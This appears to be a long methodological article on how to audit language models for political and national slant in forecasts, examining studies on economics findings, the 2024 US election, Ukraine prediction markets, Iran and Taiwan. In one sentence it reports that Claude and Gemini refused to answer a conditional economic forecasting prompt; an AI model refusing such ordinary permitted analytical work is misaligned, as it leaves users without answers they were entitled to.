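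The models did worst on the 178 findings where neither side was right. The averages imply that closed models got only about a fifth of these correct and open models about a tenth. Many of these findings were probably null results, and *EconCausal* reports that models correctly predicted only 19% of null results across its tasks. A user who asks about a policy with no measurable effect is therefore likely to read that it works or backfires.

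### The base-rate guesser

The accuracy gap is weaker evidence of slant than it looks, because 57.7% of the 878 findings that matched one side were interventionist. A guesser who knew only that rate, and who picked the interventionist result at random 57.7% of the time, would be right on 57.7% of the interventionist findings and 42.3% of the free-market ones. That gap of 15.4 points is larger than either group of models had, even though the guesser's answers lean no further toward intervention than the findings do.

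This guesser's directional error score is zero, as it should be, because its errors in the two directions cancel out. On the 371 free-market findings, the guesser wrongly names the interventionist result 371 × 0.577 = 214 times. On the 507 interventionist findings, it wrongly names the free-market result 507 × 0.423 = 214 times.

Real models have learned some economics, so a fairer comparison is a guesser who knows a share of the answers and guesses the rest at the same rate. To match the closed models' average accuracy of 69% on the 878 findings, this guesser would have to know 36% of the answers and would show a gap of about 10 points, compared with the measured 8.5. To match the open models' 60%, the guesser would have to know 18% and would show a gap of about 13 points, compared with the measured 14.2. Nearly all of the asymmetry in accuracy, and much of the difference between closed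 and open models, could come from models relying on the base rate when they can't work out the answer.

Lee and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which shares this weakness. Before any adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were 1.6 times as high on interventionist findings as on free-market ones. The partly informed guesser, set to the models' average accuracy, would show the same ratio. The regression does help test whether a preference for predicting increases explains the gap. In *EconCausal*, models were right on 78% of findings in which the cause raised the outcome and 64% of those in which it lowered it. This resembles yes-bias, and it would look like an interventionist slant if interventionists expected increases more often. But when the regression already adjusted for model, subject and difficulty, adjusting for the direction of the result shrank the coefficient by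 only 10.7%, so the preference explains little of the gap.

The directional error score is therefore better evidence, and it suggests a smaller slant. Among predictions that matched one side's expectation, 59.5% were interventionist, compared with 57.7% of the findings. When the researchers reran 16 of the models with differently worded prompts, the closed models' average score stayed between +0.4 and +2.0, and the open models' between +4.5 and +6.3.

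Scores for single models are noisy. A model that makes 300 independent errors can land about six points from zero by chance. By that measure, only Qwen 3-8B, Grok 3-mini and Llama 3.3-70B score clearly above zero, and even Claude Opus 4.6, with the lowest score (−10.2), could be neutral. The count of 15 models out of 20 also overstates the evidence, because all 20 answered the same questions and probably made many of the same mistakes.

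Four of the five most accurate models on contested findings had negative scores, meaning their errors leaned toward free markets. According to the paper, the accuracy gap also moved in that direction in the most recent releases. These models already have successors, so the study's average is a poor guide to the models people use now.

Even the directional error score can mislead, because the model had to name the single most likely result. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of the interventionist result on each of 100 findings. A perfectly calibrated model would name that result every time and be wrong 40 times, always in the same direction, for a score of +100. If the auditor asked for probabilities instead, the model would give 60% each time and its average signed error would be zero. With probabilities for 878 independent findings, an auditor could detect a slant of about four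 percentage points.

### What matching does to the score

To test whether the accuracy gap arose because free-market findings are harder to predict, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the difficulty of all 878 findings from 1 to 5. They then paired interventionist and free-market findings of equal difficulty in the same policy area, which left 352 of each kind. The average accuracy gap fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5, and the number of models with a positive directional error score rose from 15 to 18.

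The rise to 18 looks like stronger evidence of slant, but the matching itself would have produced it. The researchers kept the models' original answers and dropped 155 interventionist findings but only 19 free-market ones. The base-rate guesser's answers would have changed as little as the models' did:

| Base-rate guesser | All 878 findings | Matched 704 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventionist and free-market findings | 507 and 371 | 352 and 352 |
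| Errors that favour intervention | 214 | 203 |
| Errors that favour free markets | 214 | 149 |
| Accuracy gap | +15.4 points | +15.4 points |
| Directional error score | 0 | +15 |

On the matched list, then, a model's errors suggest more than reliance on the base rate only if it scores well above +15. The paper reports how many scores were positive after matching, but not their average. The matched accuracies (69.0% and 59.5%) would imply an average of about +13 if every wrong answer had named the other side's result. Some wrong answers were "none" or "mixed", so the true average could differ, but the matched results don't rule out guessing from the base rate.

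Matching shows that rated difficulty explains little of the accuracy gap, but the ratings are flawed because GPT-5-mini saw each finding's result when it rated the difficulty. If GPT-5-mini has an interventionist slant, free-market results will have differed from what it would predict, and it may have rated them as harder than they were. Matching on those ratings would then hide part of any slant the other models share with it.

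The accuracy gap was positive in all seven policy areas, from 1 point on trade to 15 on welfare and redistribution and 20 on healthcare. Base rates might also explain this variation. If published health studies favour intervention more often than trade studies do, a guesser who knew this would show the same pattern. The paper doesn't report the balance of findings within each area, and only 38 of the findings are about trade.

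A comparison of two Qwen models before and after chat training gives better evidence of slant:

| Model | Accuracy gap | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-14B, base | +11.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3-14B, chat | +16.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B, base | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3-8B, chat | +20.3 | +16.9 |

The base versions look like the guesser, with a clear accuracy gap and a directional error score near zero. The chat versions have a higher directional error score on the same findings, so the base rate can't explain the change. Chat training may have introduced an interventionist slant, or it may have led the models to pick the more likely result more consistently. Results from two models by one developer aren't enough to establish whether other models change in the same way.

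### Why one example didn't help

The researchers also tried showing each model one related finding before the question, as a simple remedy. Some examples had an interventionist result, some had a free-market result, and some came from uncontested research. Compared with no example, a free-market example reduced free-market answers on free-market findings by 4.6 points, and an interventionist example reduced interventionist answers on interventionist findings by 2.8 points. Both would have increased if the examples had steered the models in their own direction.

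These comparisons are rough because the conditions with examples used only 125 to 158 pairs each, and a different set of findings from the condition without examples. Individual models also reacted to the examples in opposite ways. On free-market findings, Qwen 3-14B was right 66% of the time after a free-market example and 48% after an interventionist one, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right 69% and 80% of the time, respectively.

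*EconCausal* suggests why a single example is a poor remedy. It gave 19 models the result of one study and asked them to predict the result of a related study in a different setting. One pair consisted of a field experiment on insurance subsidies in rural China and a study of a subsidised insurance exchange in the United States. When the two studies had found different effects, accuracy was 44%, compared with 56% when the models saw no example. The models tended to predict the first study's result for the second, whatever that result was, so an example pulls predictions toward a result that may or may not fit the model's political slant.

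The same habit could produce an apparent slant without any political preference. If the most famous studies of a policy found benefits, a model that applies their result everywhere will make interventionist errors by predicting benefits in settings where the policy failed.

### Are published findings a neutral yardstick?

The analysis so far treats the journals' results as the truth. If those results are slanted, a model that follows them will be slanted too but still score zero. A model without a slant could also appear to have one. Suppose each side is actually right half the time, but 57.7% of published findings are interventionist. A guesser who split the answers evenly would have a directional error score of −15, and an auditor who trusted the journals would report a free-market slant.

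Lee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to publish, so the balance of findings may not match the balance of true effects. According to *Science under Threat?* (2026), statistically significant results are more likely to be published, which may encourage researchers to search for them. This publication bias works against whichever political side expects no effect, and that side can differ from question to question. If interventionists expect a minimum wage rise to leave employment unchanged and free-marketeers expect employment to fall, missing null results would make the free-market side look right more often than it is.

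Researchers' own politics might also affect their results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The 158 researchers had first said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that opposed immigration found a significant negative effect in 11.9% of their estimates, compared with 2.8% for teams that favoured it. Five choices in setting up the analysis accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two groups.

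This result may not hold. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that a coding error had excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. After they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The experiment was also poorly suited to the comparison because, according to an article in City Journal, half the researchers wanted looser immigration laws and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

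So there is good reason to think that publication distorts the record, but the evidence that researchers' politics also distort it is disputed. Either way, a directional error score measures a model's lean relative to the literature, and the auditor should describe it that way. Restricting the answer key to studies with plans registered in advance would remove some of the distortion, because registering a plan limits how far researchers can adjust the analysis after seeing the data.

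### Forecasts for two presidents

Published findings cover policies that governments have already tried, but many users want predictions, such as how the economy would fare under one candidate or the other. Ghenis asked models that question in *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*. Ghenis runs PolicyEngine, a nonprofit that makes software for simulating economic policies, but did this work independently.

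The prompts used a technique from Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, who found that GPT-4 forecast events of 2022 better when it wrote fiction set after them. In Ghenis's version, the model writes a scene from January 2026 in which a Federal Reserve economist analyses the data for 2025. The prompt specifies that either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and supplies the figures from 2009 to 2023. The scene has to end with a number. Ghenis ran this 500 times per model and metric, and found that the models expected better results under Harris on all three metrics:

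| Advantage under Harris in 2025 | GPT-4o | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particle pollution (PM2.5) | 1.26 µg/m³ lower | 1.51 µg/m³ lower |
| Supplemental Poverty Measure | 1.76 points lower | 3.42 points lower |
| Real GDP per head (2017 dollars) | $388 higher | $802 higher |

GPT-4o-mini's forecasts differed in the same direction, while Claude and Gemini refused to answer.

The 500 runs make each model's average precise, but they don't add evidence about the economy. The experiment covers three outcomes in one country in one year. The story format adds another uncertainty, because a model writing a scene about a president may draw on novelists' and journalists' portrayals of that president as well as on economics.

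A gap in Harris's favour doesn't by itself show slant, since the candidates had different policies and one set may well have been better for growth or poverty. The size of the gaps is more suspicious, because presidents rarely change growth or poverty by so much in their first year, before Congress has passed their laws and agencies have carried them out. The World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* (2026) shows real GDP per head rising by about $1,090, or 1.6%, in 2025. GPT-4o's gap is about a third of that increase and Grok's about three quarters, though the comparison is approximate because the experiment used a different price base. Grok's poverty gap is about a quarter of the poverty rate.

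### The branch that never happened

Trump won, so official figures exist for only one of the two forecasts. What an auditor wants to know is whether the gap between them was right:

error in the gap = (Harris forecast − outcome under Harris) − (Trump forecast − outcome under Trump)

The data supply the last term and can never supply the outcome under Harris. To see why this matters, suppose a model had forecast growth in GDP per head of 1.0% under Trump and 1.6% under Harris, a gap about the size of GPT-4o's. Actual growth was 1.6%, so the Trump forecast was 0.6 points too low. The slant depends on what Harris would have achieved:

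| Growth under Harris, had she won | Error in the Harris forecast | Error in the Trump forecast | Slant toward Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1.6% | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 points |
| 1.0% | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 points |

In the top row, the model's economic forecasts are pessimistic whichever candidate governs, but its estimate of the difference between the candidates is exactly right. No statistic for 2025 can distinguish this case from those in the other two rows.

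Official figures can still show whether a model's forecast for Trump was too pessimistic. Ghenis's post reports only the gaps, so an auditor would also need the predicted levels and would have to choose which poverty measure to use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026), the poverty rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which includes taxes and benefits such as food assistance, was 13.1%, unchanged from 2024. The official poverty rate, which counts only cash income before tax, fell from 10.7% to 10.2%, the lowest on record. A model that had forecast no improvement under Trump would look accurate on the supplemental measure and too pessimistic on the official one.

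Agencies also revise the figures after publication. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrected the poverty thresholds for 2019 to 2024, so the history in the prompt was slightly wrong too. The Census Bureau's *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) puts the effect on the overall rate at 0.1 to 0.3 points, which is small next to gaps of 1.76 and 3.42 points. Revisions to growth matter more. In May 2026 the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2026) showed growth of 1.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By October the bureau had raised this to 2.1%, a change half as large as GPT-4o's gap.

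It may also be too early to judge a president's policies after a single year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *What to Watch for in Next Week's Release of Census Data* notes that the 2025 data reflect conditions before most of that year's cuts to food assistance and health care took effect. The centre campaigns against those cuts, but its point about timing doesn't depend on that position. A model that expected the cuts to raise poverty could be right about 2027 even if it was wrong about 2025.

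### Designs that stand in for the missing branch

An auditor could score only the conditional forecasts whose conditions came true, across many governments. For example, the auditor could ask a model to forecast next year's unemployment rate in all 50 US states, naming each governor's party, and compare the average signed error under Democratic and Republican governors. A national recession would affect both groups, so much of the error it caused would cancel out in the comparison. If the forecasts were 0.3 percentage points too low under Democrats and 0.3 points too high under Republicans, they would favour Democrats by 0.3 points in each group, unless that year's shocks happened to hit Democratic states harder. Repeating the test over several years would make such a coincidence less likely.

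Past policy changes allow a more direct test of causal judgments. When only some states adopt a policy, economists compare how outcomes changed in those states with how they changed in the rest, which show roughly what would have happened without the policy. But governments choose their policies, and a state that raises its minimum wage during a boom would probably have gained jobs anyway. Old policy changes also appear in training data, so a model may recall the result instead of predicting it.

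Close elections reduce the problem of choice, because luck largely determines the winner when the margin is a fraction of a percentage point. States where Democrats barely won should therefore resemble states where they barely lost. Suppose an auditor collects 200 such races for governor, 100 won by each party, and asks a model to forecast unemployment under both possible winners in each. On average, the model's forecasts are 0.6 points lower under Democrats. In the data, unemployment was 0.1 points lower in the states that Democrats won, with a standard error of 0.2. The model therefore overstates the Democrats' advantage by 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.9. This comparison estimates only the average difference, because each race shows the outcome under just one winner. The design can't test forecasts about presidents, because there are too few close presidential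 elections, and its results may not hold where one party wins easily.

Randomised trials are the cleanest source of evidence on a policy's effects, because the policy is assigned at random and the control group shows what would have happened without it. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) shows that current models can be tested this way. Vivalt gave six models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, and scored the forecasts against results released after each model's training cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised.

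The forecasts were good. On 862 questions from the latest 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was 0.021, with effects measured in standard deviations of the outcome. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given an error of 0.035, and always predicting no effect would have given 0.040. The models' uncertainty estimates were also accurate. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time.

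Vivalt did not record which political side each result would favour, but an auditor could add that. The test would be the valence regression again, with the size of the effect in place of a yes/no outcome:

forecast effect − measured effect = a + b × valence + noise

Here valence is +1 if a larger effect would support the interventionist side and −1 if it would support the free-market side. The sample is still small for detecting slant. GPT-6 Astra's typical error was about 0.15 standard deviations. If all 862 questions were contested, balanced and independent, the regression could reliably detect a slant of about 0.014 standard deviations. If the errors within each paper moved together, there would in effect be only 21 observations, and the smallest detectable slant would be about 0.09, nearly half the size of a typical effect. Many of the trials also have no obvious political side. For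 example, one question was about how an online shop's pricing would affect the chance that a visitor bought something.

The auditor would also need to choose the trials carefully. Most effects in Vivalt's sample were beneficial, and researchers seldom test programmes they expect to fail. If every contested trial tested a government programme, a model that was too optimistic about all policies would look biased towards government intervention. Including trials of policies that free-marketeers favour, such as school vouchers or lighter licensing rules, would help the auditor distinguish general optimism from political slant, because general optimism would raise the forecasts for both sides' policies.

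## Testing forecasts about wars and rival states

A model trained last year has no data on last week's fighting, so its forecasts depend on the news reports it is given. A slant in those forecasts could come from the model or from the reports. Researchers can't randomise wars, but an auditor can separate these two sources by giving one model different sets of reports, then giving several models the same set.

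### One model, five reading lists

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, did this with 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were territorial, such as whether Russia would capture a given city by a given date. The other 46 were diplomatic and covered matters such as negotiations and sanctions. At about eight dates in each market's life, models predicted what the price would be up to seven days later. They did so under five conditions:

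| Condition | What the model read |
|---|---|
| A | A description of the market and its current price data |
| B | A, plus a chart of past prices |
| C | A, plus English-language news |
| D | A, plus the chart, English news, a war map and comments by Polymarket traders |
| D-UA | D, plus Ukrainian military sources |

Western media supplied 89% of the 16,457 English articles. The Ukrainian additions included 47,009 posts from 16 Telegram channels, articles from the defence news site Militarnyi, and the General Staff's daily casualty reports.

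Three of the models had no knowledge of the outcomes. The table gives their average lean toward Russian capture in seven-day forecasts, in percentage points above the price the market actually reached:

| Model | Prices only (A) | Everything in English (D) | Ukrainian sources added (D-UA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
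| **Average** | **+2.0** | **+3.4** | **+3.2** |

The English material moved all three models toward capture, significantly so for Pro (p = 0.0001) and GPT-5-mini (p = 0.002) but not for Flash (p = 0.066). This is the study's firmest result because it doesn't depend on the market being right. The later price is the same in both conditions and cancels out:

(forecast in D − later price) − (forecast in A − later price) = forecast in D − forecast in A

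But news articles may not be the main cause of the harm. The next table shows how much larger or smaller each model's average error was than that of a forecaster who always predicted no change in the price. The last row shows a control model that had seen the outcomes.

| Model | A | B | C | D | D-UA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −4.9% | −1.6% | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +2.3% | +5.9% | +15.5% | +12.3% |
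| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +5.6% | +16.9% | +19.4% | +15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (control) | −10.4% | −8.2% | −9.6% | −9.4% | – |

News alone (C) made the first three models less accurate than prices alone. But most of Pro's loss in accuracy came when the researchers also added the chart, map and trader comments. The chart by itself had helped Pro slightly, so the map or the comments may have reduced its accuracy more than the news did. Adding one source at a time would show which. None of the models' losses from A to D was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

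### The model that knew the outcomes

The control model's training data extended past the dates on which the markets resolved. If the other models leaned toward capture only because their training data lacked the outcomes, the same text should have affected the control model less. With prices only, its lean was just 0.35 points. But when the English material raised its forecast of a capture, the change was wrong 72% of the time, judged against later prices, compared with 64–72% for the other three models. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes mainly from the sources.

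The control does not provide enough support for that conclusion. The English material barely affected the control's accuracy, which fell from 10.4% to 9.4% better than the no-change forecast. Its information about the outcomes therefore protected it from most of the harm. A count of wrong pushes treats a half-point push the same as a 20-point push.

The error rate is also hard to interpret because only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes". The price in the other 62 had to end at zero, so almost any shift toward capture would eventually have proved wrong, whatever caused it. The researchers tested the error rates against 50%, which is right only if prices rose as often as they fell. If prices fell in 70% of the weeks, a model that raised its forecasts at random would also have been wrong 70% of the time. Knowing the outcomes wouldn't change that rate, so this explanation also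 roughly accounts for the control's 72%.

The significance level is also overstated. If a model is right 36% of the time, it takes about 320 independent pushes to reach the reported p < 10⁻⁶, but there were only 65 territorial markets. The test must have treated many pushes from the same market as independent.

Falling prices might also explain the lean that models showed without any news. If prices fell by two points in an average week, a model that repeated the current price would be two points too high a week later, exactly the average in condition A. The lean grew with time, from −0.3 points at six hours to +2.0 at seven days, as this explanation predicts. The researchers compared the models' accuracy with that of a no-change forecast, and an auditor should compare their directional lean with that forecast's too.

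### Pro-Russian, pro-attacker or pro-yes

In the territorial markets, "yes" meant a Russian capture, so a model biased toward answering "yes" would look pro-Russian. News articles could strengthen that bias. The study includes two relevant checks, but neither is conclusive.

For the first, the researchers asked the inverted question, whether Russia would *fail* to capture the city. They report only the direction in which the two answers contradicted each other. Among the control model's contradictions, cases where the original question lowered the chance of capture and the inverted one raised it outnumbered the reverse by 47 to 1. These answers contradict each other only if both changes refer to the chance of capture. If they do, the model lowered its estimate for whichever event the question named, which is the opposite of yes-bias. But the ratio doesn't show how common or how large the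 contradictions were, and it covers only the one model that had access to the outcomes. Average forecasts for both wordings from the other three models would be much more informative.

The second check is the diplomatic markets, where English material did not reduce accuracy and slightly improved Flash's (p = 0.03). A general bias toward yes should appear there too, but the researchers report accuracy for these markets, not signed error. If a larger share of the diplomatic events happened, the same upward push would have been in the right direction more often and hurt accuracy less.

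Models have leaned toward "yes" in at least some diplomatic markets. All three models without knowledge of the outcomes gave a 91–95% chance that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before June, reasoning that he would dress formally for a papal funeral. The control gave 33%. Zelenskyy had avoided suits since the invasion as a political statement. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a trading test with 21 models, most of them switched from "no" to "yes" on a ceasefire in Ukraine on a single day in October 2025, when the news included Zelenskyy's remark that the Gaza deal brought hope for Ukraine. The market price barely moved. Other models may lean toward "no". *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) classifies GPT-4o that way, though it classifies GPT-5.4 as leaning toward "yes".

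Khandoga and colleagues also examined the models' written reasoning. "Advance into" appeared 77 times near mentions of Russia and never near mentions of Ukraine, and "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times while "if Ukraine succeeds" never did. Such an imbalance is to be expected when a model has to estimate whether Russia will capture a city, because it will naturally write about Russia advancing.

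The researchers call the English coverage "offense-dominant", meaning that it makes attacks seem likelier to succeed. This differs from favouring Russia, and capture questions can't tell the two apart. Three kinds of question could separate all the explanations. The table shows the error each would produce if it shifted forecasts by three points:

| Explanation | Will Russia take the city? | Will Ukraine retake the city? | Will Ukraine hold the city? |
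|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-bias | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Lean toward Russia | +3 | −3 | −3 |
| Lean toward the attacker | +3 | +3 | −3 |

### What adding Ukrainian sources can show

The Ukrainian sources reduced the average lean from 3.4 points to 3.2. They reversed more than half of the shift that the English material had caused in Flash, but only 18% of the shift in GPT-5-mini and 4% in Pro. All three models became more accurate on territorial markets, though the improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers treated each market as one observation (p = 0.10–0.37). On diplomatic markets, the added sources increased the error of Flash and Pro by about 6%.

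All 16 Telegram channels are Ukrainian, and some belong to serving commanders. Their posts may have corrected a distortion in the English coverage or added an opposite one. Either effect would lower forecasts of Russian captures, and because almost none of the captures happened by the deadline, either would look like an improvement. The authors say they were testing the value of Ukrainian sources, not of balanced ones.

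A fuller test would add a condition with Russian military sources, another with both sides' sources, and a third with an equal amount of unrelated text, to show whether forecasts change merely because the prompt is longer. The test also needs to control for language, because models tend to discount sources in Russian when sources in different languages conflict, according to *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). If the auditor left each side's posts in the original language, a difference in their influence might reflect the language instead of the content. Translating everything into English would remove the language difference but lose some nuance.

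### A market with a lean of its own

Using Polymarket as the reference forecast reduces the number of questions needed, but Polymarket overstated the probability of Russian captures by 3.5 points on average compared with what happened.

That figure is less certain than its reported p-value (below 10⁻⁷) implies. The test treated 382 price readings as independent, though several came from each market. The reported effect size implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If each market's readings counted as a single observation, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 6.5 points. It would be wider if one Russian breakthrough could decide several markets. With each market weighted equally, two more captures among the 65 markets would have removed most of the gap.

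Some of the overstatement may come from the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency for unlikely outcomes in betting markets to cost more than they are worth, rather than from anything to do with Russia. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents, which corresponds to a 10% chance, lost 6.3% on average when each contract counted equally. Weighted by money spent, they lost 19%, though the confidence interval included zero. When the researchers grouped related contracts and gave each group equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Even a 19% loss is less than two percentage points on a contract that costs under 10 cents, so for such cheap contracts the bias could explain only part of a 3.5-point gap.

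An auditor also shouldn't apply a correction estimated on another subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* found that the combination of subject and time left accounted for 26% of the calibration pattern in prediction markets, more than any other component. In *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), once trading had begun, markets on whether people would achieve their own goals overstated the chance of "yes" by 2.2 to 4.8 points more than other markets did.

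The market's lean matters most for the models' total error, which has two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − later price) + (later price − outcome)

Khandoga and colleagues write that English material brought the models to +3.4, "nearly matching the market's overestimation" of 3.5. But the 3.4 is measured from the market price and the 3.5 from the outcome, so they should be added rather than compared. The forecasts were about 6.9 points too high if the later prices were still 3.5 points too high, or about 4.9 points too high if prices had already fallen by two points in the week. They acknowledge that the true distortion is probably larger than their estimates.

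Showing the models the price could also hide bias, since Cho and Koshiyama found that models' bias disappeared when the prompt stated the probability. Every condition in the Ukraine study supplied the current price, so even condition A can't show what the models would have forecast from training alone. An auditor could add a condition without a price and score those forecasts against outcomes.

Polymarket settles these markets using front-line maps from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, and DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping group. The models also read ISW reports and cited them in about half their forecasts. An error in ISW's mapping could therefore affect a forecast and its recorded outcome in the same way, and the audit would not detect it.

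### Iran and 22 conflict zones

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the 2026 war with Iran. The study chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave each model the same news up to each moment. The models then answered 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The war began after the models' training, so they couldn't have memorised the outcomes.

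The researchers scored each model as 1 minus its average absolute error, so a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.50. The two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored 0.73 and 0.75. The US models scored 0.63 (GPT-5.4), 0.73 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.75 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The scores show no national pattern in accuracy, but they don't distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low. If the Chinese models overestimated Iran's chances and the US models overestimated Israel's by the same amount, their scores would still match.

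Because the researchers published results for each question, an auditor could code which side each outcome favours and calculate signed errors. The result would be weak, since all 42 outcomes come from the opening phase of one war, and some questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, favour neither side. The news archive may be more useful because it includes Fox News and the BBC as well as Al Jazeera and Middle East Eye, so researchers could repeat the questions with only Western or only regional outlets.

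A model that gives the same answer to every question about a country can appear to favour that country. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models whether deaths from armed conflict in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries, including Myanmar and Yemen, that get little English-language media coverage relative to the amount of violence there. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed five escalations, including Israel's in October 2023. GPT-4o treated Iran the same way as Israel, but an auditor who tested it only on Israel might have concluded that it favoured the Israeli government by playing down the risk of war.

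Nemkova also argues that the models ignored information that a simple statistical model used successfully, but in the main test they received only the country's name and the dates, while the statistical model had recent data on deaths. When Nemkova gave the models three months of event counts, they did worse in most countries. GPT-4o's overall F1 score, which combines the share of escalations a model predicts with the share of its warnings that are correct, fell from 0.333 to 0.168. Like the Ukraine results, this drop is a reason to test each source separately before assuming that more information helps.

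### National leanings in what models write

Much more research examines which country's side models take. These studies measure stances rather than probabilities, so they can't show whether a model's forecasts are slanted. They are still useful for choosing which countries and languages to test.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, collected 109 historical events on which two of China, the Soviet Union, the UK and the US disagreed. Models read a neutral description and both national viewpoints, then picked one or answered that both were right or both wrong. On US–China events, they chose as follows:

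| Model (country of developer) | US view | Chinese view | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

Neither the Chinese nor the Russian model favoured China, so a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict which country its model will favour. Only 14 events pitted the US against China, though, and a preference for one view may reflect how well the researchers presented it. They used AI models to draft some of the viewpoints before revising them.

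Asking the models to be unbiased changed little, but telling them to answer as Chinese patriots raised the share of answers choosing China's view to at least 93%. When the researchers labelled each viewpoint with the other country's name, the share of "both wrong" answers rose from 0% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini and from 5% to 76% for Llama. The models often seem to have responded to the mismatch between view and country instead of simply following the name.

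Salnikov and colleagues found that translating the prompts into Chinese, Russian or French made little difference. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found the reverse when models wrote freely. They gave four models 36,000 writing requests each, in English and Chinese, on 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the US. Subtracting the share of critical responses from the share of supportive ones gives these figures, in percentage points:

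| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

On China issues, all four models became more supportive in Chinese. On US issues, the American models became more supportive and the Chinese ones more critical. Across all 60 issues, language had a slightly larger effect than the developer's country (0.066 against 0.056 on a measure of how much the stances differed). But a positive text can count as support on a US issue while favouring China, because the US list includes closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

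Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by coding which side each statement favours. They also paired every statement with its reverse. For example, one version says a US commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other says the opposite. Averaging the two coded answers cancels out a tendency to agree with everything. The territorial markets in Ukraine also needed this step.

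On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. Mistral's model agreed with statements more than any other, but scored +0.05 once its tendency to agree cancelled out. All 11 models were more pro-China in Mandarin, by 0.84 points on average. Portuguese shifted them by only 0.12, so the change is mostly specific to Mandarin. The models included GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, so this study is better evidence about recent models than the other two.

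### From stances to forecasts about Taiwan and Gaza

Numerical judgments may depend less on the prompt's language than written opinions do. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), models scored countries' political development over time, and translating the prompt had little effect on the scores. The models often reasoned in English even when prompted in other languages. If this also holds for forecasts, a model could write much more favourably about China in Mandarin than in English and still give the same probabilities in both.

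No published study appears to have tested whether models' forecasts about Taiwan change with the language of the question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty to 17 models and found that 15 answered inconsistently in Chinese and English, but it too measured stances rather than forecasts. An auditor could test forecasts cheaply by asking each model in both languages how likely China is to blockade Taiwan before 2028, repeating the question many times and comparing the averages. A persistent gap would show, even before 2028, that at least one of the two forecasts was wrong.

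Deciding which side the gap favoured would be harder. Someone sympathetic to Beijing might call a blockade unlikely because they see China as peaceful, or likely because they see a blockade as justified. It is clearer which side an answer favours when the question is about consequences, such as whether a blockade would force Taiwan to negotiate within six months.

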